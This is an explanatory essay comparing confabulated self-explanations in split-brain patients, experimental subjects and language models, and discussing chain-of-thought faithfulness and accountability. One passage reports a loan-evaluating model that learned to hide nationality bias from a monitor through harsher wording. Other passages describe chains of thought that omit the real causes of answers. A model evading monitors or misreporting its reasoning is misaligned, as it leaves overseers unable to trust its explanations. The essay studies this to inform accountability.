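# Confabulated Self-Explanations in People and AI Systems, and What They Mean for Accountability

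## What a confabulated self-explanation is and why accountability relies on explanations

A self-explanation is an agent's own statement of why it decided or acted as it did. It is confabulated if it is false or has no proper grounds, but the agent does not intend to deceive. Clinicians see confabulation in patients with damaged memories. Psychologists have found that healthy people do something similar when they explain everyday choices, and researchers have recently documented a comparable mismatch between explanations and the causes of behavior in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This matters for accountability because people investigating a bad decision often begin by asking the decision-maker for reasons.

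An invented case helps separate the possibilities. Ruth, who runs a company's payroll office, has two finalists for one job, Daniel and Amina. She hires Daniel, partly because he has already used the company's payroll software and partly because Amina's name put her off. If Amina's application had carried a name like Daniel's, Ruth would have hired her.

Amina asks why. If Ruth answers that Daniel had the better references, knowing that the name was the deciding factor, she is lying. She is confabulating if she gives the same answer but believes it. She remembers reading the references, and good references are a respectable reason for hiring someone, so she takes them to have been her reason, though they played no part. Or she might answer that Daniel already knew the software. This is true, and it did count, but it leaves out the deciding factor. The omission may be deliberate or innocent,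 depending on whether Ruth is aware of what she left out.

The lie and the confabulation are, word for word, the same sentence, so Amina cannot tell them apart by studying it.

Ordinary error also differs from confabulation. If Ruth misreads Amina's CV, believes Amina has two years of experience when she has twelve, and rejects her for that reason, then "she had too little experience" correctly explains the decision. The mistake is about Amina, and anyone who checks the CV can correct it. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) distinguishes an accurate explanation that rests on a false belief from a confabulation, where the explanation itself is wrong. She also points out that "why?" is ambiguous. Some people hear it as a request for justification and give good reasons for a choice without meaning that those reasons produced it.

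### From the clinic to ordinary life

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. Bortolotti illustrates the clinical sense with Henry, a character modelled on a real patient. Frontal brain damage has impaired Henry's memory. He has four children and has been married for thirty years, but he says he married four months ago. When asked how he can then have four children, he says he adopted them. Both answers are false, and he believes both. He gives the second to defend the first, and it is a sensible guess given the little he still knows.

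William Hirstein, in *Brain Fiction* (2005), argued that confabulation occurs in very different conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, a form of blindness in which patients deny being blind, and split-brain syndrome, in which patients use one half of the brain to explain actions whose real prompt reached only the other half. He defined confabulation as making ill-grounded claims without knowing they are ill-grounded, when one should know. Other definitions require the claim to be false. Bortolotti prefers Hirstein's emphasis on grounds, because someone with no access to the relevant evidence may still be right by luck.

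That definition also covers people without brain damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* describes research suggesting that people can act on stereotypes without intending to, and gives the hypothetical example of a man who sincerely believes in equality at work but hires men over equally qualified women. If asked why, he would probably cite something about the candidates.

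He does know whom he hired. So does Ruth, and she knows that she prefers Daniel, but she doesn't know what caused the preference. Peter Carruthers and Krista Lawlor have taken confabulation as evidence that people have no special authority about their own minds. Bortolotti replies that their standard is too demanding, since people can know their attitudes and choices without knowing how these came about. Finding the causes usually takes systematic study of behaviour, and introspection does not reveal them. Her reply seems right, but it doesn't help Amina much, because she asked about the cause.

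Ruth could have said "I don't know", but she is unaware of her ignorance. Bortolotti describes several ways the accurate explanation can be unavailable. Ruth may never have heard that names sway recruiters. She may have learned it on a training course but refuse to apply it to herself because she thinks she is fair. Or she may have heard the explanation and dismissed it because a name seems too silly a basis for a hiring decision.

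Writers on AI often use "confabulation" much more loosely. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the American standards agency, applies the word to any false content that a generative system presents with confidence, such as a wrong date. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for cases where a model answers a question wrongly, without expressing uncertainty, however the user words it. Both usages concern errors about the world, which are better called factual errors. NIST also mentions "confabulated logic" that purports to justify a system's answer, which is much closer to what Ruth did.

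### Language models and their chains of thought

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text and then train it further to follow instructions. To answer a question, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each prediction takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, and nobody can tell directly from those operations why the model gave a particular answer.

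A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working, before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. Every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so these steps can help produce the answer, and models often do better with them.

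When a user asks for an explanation after the model has answered, the model generates it by the same process of prediction that produced the answer, with the question, the answer and the request as input. The explanation may happen to be correct, but it cannot have influenced the answer.

A chain of thought written before an answer does not necessarily influence it either. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has settled on before the chain begins. The chain is then a post hoc rationalisation, meaning reasons constructed after a decision they did not produce.

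It is harder to say whether a model can be sincere when it explains itself. Classical speech act theory counts a statement as honest when the speaker believes it, and *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) bases its formal definition on this view. The paper concedes that its system cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a claim nor its denial, and a language model asked for its reasons may be such a speaker. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that current AI systems cannot lie at all, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it, and that the interests at stake belong to the organisations that deploy the systems. This seems too strong as a blanket rule. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) find it difficult to attribute beliefs to models and think the question may have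 no definite answer for current ones, but they also see early signs that models are capable of strategic deception.

A weaker notion of sincerity avoids most of the dispute. By this standard, a model's self-explanation is sincere if the model is not concealing a separate, contrary account. Ruth is concealing a second account from Amina if she is lying, but not if she is confabulating. Researchers can look for a second account in a model's chain of thought or internal activity without deciding whether the model believes anything. For example, an explanation is insincere by this standard if the final answer cites only an applicant's references but the chain of thought records that her name counted against her.

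Some cases are still hard to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to evaluate loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide the role of nationality, or it may only have acquired a reflex of using harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say that further investigation would be needed to know.

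### Checking an explanation against the cause

Most measurements of explanations ignore the explainer's intention and assess faithfulness, which is whether an explanation names the factors that actually produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood how the model worked would not need one.

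An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it because the odd-looking explanations would make them wary, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

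In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model adjust how a compiler translated programs and explain why each adjustment should make them run faster. The adjustments helped 72% of the time, but the stated mechanism matched the measurements only 41% of the time, even though the explanations were coherent throughout. Explaining why an action works is not quite the same as explaining why the model chose it, but the results show that coherence is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

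According to Barez and colleagues, an explanation is faithful only if each stated step affects the answer, the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, and the account includes every causally important factor, though it need not list every internal calculation. A step has no effect if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. By this standard, Ruth's remark about the software is entirely true but unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning, while admitting that this is not strictly required. Soundness is better left out of the definition, since a decision-maker can reason badly and report the bad reasoning accurately.

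The basic test is to establish the cause by some means other than the explanation, then check whether the explanation includes it. The first step is often a counterfactual test, which means rerunning the decision with one factor changed. In the triangle example, the changed factor could be a false line added to the question, stating that 5, 12 and 13 make 32. If a model that used to answer 30 now answers 32, the added line changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the line. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may instead copy the 32 into its last step as if it had done the sum.

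Over many questions, this gives a disclosure rate, which is the share of explanations that mention a known factor in cases where that factor changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measures the faithfulness of chains of thought this way, inserting hints into multiple-choice questions and counting only the cases where the hint changed the answer. If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the explanations mention it, the rate is 25%.

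The 150 explanations that don't mention the hint left out something that made a difference. An investigator learns less from the other 50, because an explanation that mentions the hint may still omit another cause or include steps that had no effect. A low rate of mentioning the hint is therefore stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a high rate is of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, adds that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and asked for a graded standard under which an explanation could be faithful enough for a particular use.

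### What accountability asks of an explanation

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what people want it for. Jacovi and Goldberg's companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), lists several uses drawn from research into human explanation: making better decisions, checking whether the explainer has understood, correcting the explainer, assigning blame to some part of the reasoning, and justifying or persuading. Of these, only persuasion works as well with a false explanation as with a true one.

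Amina wants to contest the decision. She was told that references settled it, so she collects evidence that hers were stronger. She may win that argument and still not get the job, because the references never mattered. The company wants to find the fault and prevent it from happening again, so it rewrites its guidance on references, but Ruth still rejects the next applicant whose name puts her off. If someone has to take the blame, it may be a referee who wrote a lukewarm letter.

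Explanations that misreport a model's reasoning can also mislead engineers. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its chain of thought lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the chain of thought will look for a failure to detect objects, when the system misclassified an object it had detected. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge assumes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

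AI researchers commonly rely on explanations in this way. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, the latest from June 2025, and used GPT-4o to classify how each paper treated them. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The share was higher in fields where mistakes can do more harm, with 14 of 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots.

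The familiar methods for exposing liars don't catch a confabulator like Ruth, because they rely on a difference between what people say and what they know. An oath gives witnesses a reason to say what they know, cross-examination can expose slips by a witness who has to keep a false story separate from the truth, and a search of private messages may turn up the true version. But Ruth will swear to the references and repeat the story consistently, and her emails may well mention references too. She will give the same answer even if she is promised that nothing she says will count against her.

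Lie detectors for AI also miss confabulated explanations, by design. Smith and colleagues define their target as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and they expressly exclude models that are merely incorrect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) has a simpler target, statements that a model believes to be false. A confabulated explanation fits neither definition, so even a perfect detector of either kind would not flag it, and we still wouldn't know whether the references affected the decision.

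## Split-brain patients and other clinical cases

In experiments with split-brain patients, the researchers knew what had caused an action because they had supplied the cause, so they could compare it with the reason the patient gave. Someone watching Ruth choose between Daniel and Amina could not have made that comparison, because they could not have seen that a name decided her choice.

Split-brain patients are people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. The cut keeps a seizure that starts on one side from spreading to the other. The operation is now rare, and UC Santa Barbara describes it as a last resort in a few parts of the world.

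The experiments rely on the fact that each hemisphere first receives what lies on the opposite side of the point where a person is looking. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. An intact corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres, so people can name an object on either side. Once the operation has cut it, a picture on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most patients cannot produce speech.

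In daily life patients move their eyes, so both hemispheres soon receive much the same view. Experimenters therefore ask the patient to stare at a dot and show a picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move there. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, showed it for 100 to 150 milliseconds.

Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients as a graduate student in the early 1960s. The first, a man known as W.J., could name things on either side before his surgery, as Gazzaniga recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), he reports that after surgery the first three patients said they saw nothing when a picture appeared on the left, but could easily point to a similar object. W.J.'s performance before surgery makes it unlikely that epilepsy alone explains this.

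### The chicken and the shovel

In the best-known trial, Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux tested a boy called P.S. to find out how a patient would explain something that his right hemisphere had made him do.

Researchers showed P.S., a split-brain patient, a chicken's claw on the right, so that it reached his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left, so that it reached his right hemisphere. They then asked him to choose the best match for each from a set of small pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which goes with the claw, and his left hand to a shovel, which goes with the snow. When they asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, P.S. said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

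The experimenters had good grounds for rejecting this reason, because they had chosen both pictures and controlled which hemisphere received each one. The right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, had received the snow scene. Both hands regularly picked the correct card, so the left hand is unlikely to have picked the shovel by chance. The left hemisphere, which produced the spoken explanation, had received only the claw. In the 1977 tests, P.S. also could not name words that had reached only his right hemisphere, even though he spelled out sensible answers to them with letter tiles.

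Some doubt remains about what P.S. meant. Bortolotti pointed out that "why?" is ambiguous, and P.S. may have taken it as a request for a justification. If so, his answer made sense, because a shovel is useful in a chicken shed.

Trials with commands leave less room for that reading. *A Little History Goes a Long Way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how experimenters flashed "stand up" to P.S.'s right hemisphere. He stood up, and when they asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." This claim about his own motive was wrong. In a similar example from Macmillan's textbook chapter *Our Divided Brain*, the command is "walk" and the patient explains that he is going into the house to get a Coke. "I don't know" would have been an accurate answer in both cases.

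### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that generates explanations for whatever the person does or experiences, using the information available in that hemisphere. In P.S.'s case, this information included the claw, the chicken and the sight of his own hand on the shovel, so his explanation was about chickens. Gazzaniga holds that the same process runs constantly in everyone, and suggests that it makes people feel like a single self even though many separate brain processes produce their behaviour.

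Generalizing from P.S. to everyone requires separate evidence, and the Scientific American article provides some. In one experiment, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time, but people look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time. Guessing "top" on 80% of trials without knowing the order would be expected to give the same score (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). When only the right hemisphere does the task, it uses the better strategy of always choosing the top. In memory tests, the left hemisphere of split-brain patients also produces many more false memories than the right.

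These results fit the idea that processes in the left hemisphere look for order, even where there is none. They are much weaker evidence about self-explanation. Someone who looks for a pattern in a random sequence, and says so, has described her own strategy correctly, even if she wrongly believes that the light follows a pattern.

Cognitive dissonance offers a rival account of why P.S. gave reasons at all. According to LeDoux and colleagues, the researchers drew on Leon Festinger's theory that people find a mismatch between what they expect and what happens stressful, and try to reduce it. On this account, P.S. noticed his body doing something he had not set out to do, and giving a reason made this less disturbing. If dissonance fully explains confabulation, people should confabulate mainly when their own behaviour surprises them. Ruth was not surprised to find herself preferring Daniel,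 so her false explanation would need another source. A constantly running interpreter would explain her case as well. The trials with P.S. cannot show which account is right, because in all of them he did something that his speaking hemisphere had no reason to expect.

### A handful of unusual patients

Few patients could have taken the command tests, which require a right hemisphere that can understand a written instruction but cannot speak. The review *Cerebral Lateralization and Specialization in Human Central Nervous System* lists only two patients who could take them, P.S. and V.P., and three who could not. Gazzaniga came to think that even his first three patients were unusual, because most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even the most rudimentary language.

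It is also unclear how often the patients who could be tested gave false reasons. LeDoux and colleagues write in their 2020 history that P.S. "routinely" told a story that made sense of his responses, but they don't report the number of trials or how often he admitted he didn't know.

P.S. also had an unusual medical history. At about the age of two he had severe convulsions, which apparently started in the left temporal region and may have encouraged language to develop on both sides of his brain. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga warned that his case revealed what can exist "rather than what necessarily exists normally". They were writing about language and consciousness in the right hemisphere, but the warning applies equally to his explanations.

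Myers (1984), in a thesis on split-brain patients, acknowledged worries about small samples, individual differences and the effects of long-term epilepsy. Myers replied that each patient's two hemispheres serve as matched controls for each other, and that surgeons had operated well after the hemispheres normally specialise. This is a good defence of comparisons between a patient's hemispheres, but it does not help much with claims about how healthy people explain themselves, which would need healthy people as controls.

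In some split-brain patients, surgeons cut all the main connections between the hemispheres. In others they cut only the corpus callosum, or something in between. Patients' abilities can also change after surgery. One patient, J.W., began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation, so researchers could no longer assume that his spoken answers reflected only what had reached his left hemisphere.

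A split-brain patient's drawing nearly misled Gazzaniga and a colleague into thinking that his hemispheres were still exchanging information. They flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and asked him to draw what he saw. He drew a bow and arrow, which suggested that his brain had combined the words. The researchers then tried "sky" and "scraper", which are harder to combine on a page. If his brain were combining the words, he should have drawn a tall building. Instead, he drew a sky above a comb-like scraper. One hemisphere had directed the drawing of its own word, and the other had then added its word on top, so the words were combined only on paper.

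The first interpretation was plausible and fitted everything the researchers had seen. They discovered the mistake by changing the words, which is a counterfactual test. They could not have found it by studying the first drawing, however closely.

### How divided are the patients?

Gazzaniga's account depends on the speaking hemisphere lacking the information that prompted the action, but recent work has complicated this. In *Split-Brain* (2020), a joint review by researchers from different sides of the debate, De Haan, Corballis and colleagues agree that perception is largely split. Most patients cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides match. But patients can report, in words or with either hand, that something has appeared anywhere in view and where it is. When patients in the early studies said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what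 was there.

The review also describes a patient whom Yair Pinto and colleagues tested in 2017. He was better at matching pictures when they were shown on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they were shown on the right. It made no difference whether he answered with his left hand, right hand or voice, though on the classic account it should have made a large one.

Researchers disagree about why. In the summary on OUPblog, Pinto's group proposed that one conscious agent sees the whole visual field and controls the whole body, but that information from the two sides stays separate. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of one patient, supports this view. The patient did not automatically integrate information across the midline, and was unaware of this, but could still do so deliberately. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga favour cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere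 prompts a tiny movement of the eyes or face that gives the other a clue. Deeper brain connections, which the surgery spares, may also carry some information. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two.

Newer patients again appear to support the classic picture, at least where the cut is complete. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four people in Germany. The three with a complete cut showed clear signs of disconnection. One of them, a woman called TJ, could locate a touch on her fingers in 26 of 26 trials when she answered with the same hand, but in only 4 of 30 when she answered with the other. The fourth patient, whose surgeons had left about one centimetre of the corpus callosum intact, scored 10 out of 10 both ways and showed no disconnection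 on any test. A small remnant can evidently make a large difference, so results from earlier patients without good brain scans call for caution.

TJ also gave what may be a new example of confabulation while trying to copy patterns with coloured blocks, a task that split-brain patients often do better with the left hand. Using her right hand, she could not even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly completed most of the patterns. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter produced her explanation, but they call the observation anecdotal because she attempted only two patterns with her right hand. Anyone who couldn't copy a pattern might have guessed that their eyesight was to blame.

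The dispute about one mind or two matters less for P.S.'s explanations than it might seem, because his stated reason left out the snow in either case. If he had two minds, the one that spoke had not seen the snow, and if he had one, he had seen it in some sense but could not draw on it when he spoke. The recent findings do undermine the assumption that nothing passes between the hemispheres, so experimenters have to check what each patient can report rather than infer it from the surgery.

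### When the false account has another source

Other clinical confabulations look similar but arise differently. Henry, the patient with memory damage who said he had adopted his four children, was filling a gap in his memory of his own past. He had once known the facts, but his damaged brain no longer retrieved them properly or rejected wrong memories. In the split-brain patient, the snow scene never reached the speaking hemisphere, so that hemisphere had no memory of it to retrieve.

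A patient with denial of paralysis, which can follow a stroke, may insist that she can move her paralyzed left arm. If a doctor asks her to lift it, she may say that she already has, or that the arm is tired. Neurologists have suggested that the brain fails to register that the movement did not happen, or that the patient has lost some of her ability to revise beliefs in response to evidence. Her false account is mainly about what her body can do, and the excuse about tiredness lets her maintain it, much as Henry's adoption story let him maintain his.

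These differences affect how each patient's account could be corrected. If the snow scene were moved to the right side, P.S. could name it at once. Telling the stroke patient that her arm is paralysed may have no effect, even while she looks at it.

One well-controlled case, such as P.S. standing up to "stretch," is enough to refute the idea that people who give a fluent, confident reason must have had access to the cause. But it does not show how often healthy people do the same, because his surgeons had cut the connection that would normally have carried the information and the experimenters had blocked other routes. To find out how often people like Ruth, whose corpus callosum is intact, misreport their reasons, researchers have to influence healthy people's choices and then ask them to explain those choices.

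## Experiments comparing people's stated reasons with measured causes

To test whether recruiters like Ruth respond to names, a researcher could give two groups of recruiters the same application, with a name like Amina's on one version and a name like Daniel's on the other. If the researcher assigns recruiters to the groups at random, and the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their decisions must come from the name. The researcher can then ask the recruiters what influenced them and compare their answers with the measured effect.

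Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made this kind of comparison famous with *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which they reviewed many earlier experiments and added several small ones of their own. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, someone who is asked for a reason looks for a plausible cause, and this feels like introspection.

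In the best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a store took part in what they thought was a consumer survey. They looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which pair was the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when interviewers asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence choices through the smell of the garments. They suspected that people shop from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen everything.

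In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

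People can also say that something influenced them when it had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a short documentary, in some screenings with a power saw running in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

In 1931, Norman Maier found that people could both overlook a hint that had helped them solve a problem and credit one that had not. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. People who were stuck typically found it within 45 seconds of Maier casually setting a cord in motion, but fewer than a third said this had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier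 twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had established was useless. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped them and the moving cord had not.

### Guessing like an outsider

If people work out their reasons from what seems plausible, an outsider who knows the situation should be able to produce the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in a hiring experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed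 how such factors would affect their ratings of someone.

The table gives the results as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation near 0 means that one is of little use for predicting the other.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
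| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but so did the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people know that good grades are supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports were close to useless, and the observers' guesses were about as bad.

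Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report must be more accurate than an observer's guess. A correct report alone is not enough, because the person may have applied a common belief that happens to be true in this case. The test is meant to detect what philosophers call privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence would lack.

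The correlations are less decisive than they look. Each one compares averages for only five factors, and an average can hide individuals who knew what had influenced them. Critics later objected that Nisbett and his associates had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. The critics reanalysed the data from the counsellor experiment and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes.

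### What a group effect says about one person

In the detergent example, suppose 100 students learn a word pair and 20 of them later name Tide, the target answer. About ten would have named it anyway. Those ten may be right that they thought of Tide because their mothers use it, but the experiment doesn't show which students they are. It shows that the word pairs influenced the group, not that any particular student's explanation is wrong. This is a problem for courts and others who have to judge individual cases.

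When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. Depending on the target word, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244% of the estimated number who had been influenced. For some words, then, far more students reported an influence than were likely to have been influenced, which suggests that the students who said yes were also guessing.

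The stocking experiment supports a firmer conclusion about individuals. The pairs were identical, so anyone who said that one had a finer knit was wrong about the stockings. But position cannot explain every choice. Some people picked the left-most pair, and some of those who picked the right-most would have picked it by chance. Choice blindness experiments, in which researchers secretly hand people the option they rejected, come closer to showing that a particular person's explanation is false.

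A related objection is that participants had to report on a comparison they had never made. The effect of the spilled coffee is the difference between the judgments of readers who learned about it and those who didn't. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so to report the effect she had to imagine how she would have reacted to the other. An observer has to do much the same thing, which may be why observers' answers agreed with participants'. Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without a hint, but a person who has read one version of a file can't read the other as if for the first time.

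This objection is weaker against the stocking experiment, where people had all four pairs in front of them and could have noticed that they were the same. But philosophers dispute what that experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper may know that the last pair struck her as the softest without knowing why, much as Ruth knows that she prefers Daniel.

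Nisbett and Wilson themselves raised several doubts about their experiments. Shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. The factors they studied may often have been only part of the cause, so participants could have been right that something else mattered more. The researchers had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often people get their reasons wrong in ordinary life.

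### When people report their reasons accurately

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged one body of research in which people described their own judgments fairly well. In these studies, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores or stockbrokers rated shares, then said how much weight they had given each piece of information. Researchers worked out the actual weights from the pattern of judgments. The stated and actual weights differed seriously, but almost every study found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson thought that these professionals were merely reciting rules they had learned in training. They suggested that a stockbroker's account of how a colleague weighs the evidence might predict the stockbroker's own weights as well as his account of himself did.

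Nearly fifty years later, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test along these lines, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which varied on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. Because each participant made so many choices, the researchers could estimate that person's actual weights instead of relying on a group average. Participants had also seen every attribute vary, so they were being asked about comparisons they had made.

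The reported and estimated weights matched closely. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants only lowered the correlations to 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists and others in the field to predict the average correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

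People were less accurate at describing how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had weighed everything or used a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% identified the method that best fit their choices, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Some people were almost perfectly accurate about their choices, and others did worse than chance. None of the personal traits the researchers measured, including how insightful people thought they were, explained much of the difference.

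Morris and colleagues also compared participants with observers, and this time the participants were more accurate. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The participants received no such bonus, yet their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. This is good evidence that people have some privileged access to how they choose.

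Nisbett and Wilson could accept part of this result, since they never denied that people have private knowledge of what they paid attention to and intended. Someone who decides early on to choose the larger home each time can remember that decision. Morris and colleagues considered a different explanation, that participants had theories about their own tastes which observers lacked. They found that observers who resembled a participant in characteristics such as age and background did no better than other observers. That counts against theories shared within a demographic group, but participants could still have had theories specific to themselves.

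The study does not overturn the stocking result, because its participants reported on a different kind of influence. They were told at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, and the screen listed the attributes that could matter. Nobody asked them whether a home's position on the screen had affected their choices. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would be right about influences that are noticeable and plausible, and wrong about the rest. Ruth might describe quite accurately how she weighed software experience against references, and still not know that a name had influenced her.

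### Reasons that follow the verdict

People sometimes keep a moral judgment even when they can no longer give a reason for it. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people said this was wrong and pointed to dangers the story had ruled out, such as birth defects. When the interviewer reminded them of these details, some admitted they could not explain their view but kept it. Haidt took this to show that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people add the reasoning afterwards.

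Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many people don't believe the story. If they think the siblings probably suffered, or ran a serious risk of it, concern about harm may have been their real reason. This is hard to rule out because the interviews, unlike the stocking and counsellor experiments, did not measure the cause of the judgment separately.

Hiring experiments can measure how a candidate's sex affects evaluations by changing it. In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for police chief, a traditionally male job. Evaluators tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had, but they did not do this for the woman. They did not describe the man as better qualified than a woman with the same record. Evaluators who redefined the job in this way also considered themselves more objective. In a further experiment,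 the discrimination disappeared when people committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidate's sex.

If Ruth worked like these evaluators, even her true remark about Daniel's software experience would be suspect, because she might have thought the software mattered much less if Amina had known it instead.

The main finding has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reran the police chief experiment with a much larger sample, combined with materials from a later study by the same pair. Men slightly favoured the female candidates, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and women showed no consistent preference. The candidate's sex had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. Among evaluators who considered themselves highly objective, the criteria did shift, but in favour of women. Of 194 researchers who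 had forecast the results, 184 expected the men to discriminate against women.

Attitudes may have changed in the fifteen years between the studies, or the small original samples may have given a misleading result. Tierney and colleagues found most support for the idea that participants now recognise this kind of study and try not to look sexist, since those who had taken part in a similar study were more likely to favour women. If so, some participants knew that the candidate's sex was affecting their answers, and any other reason they gave would be closer to a cover story than a confabulation.

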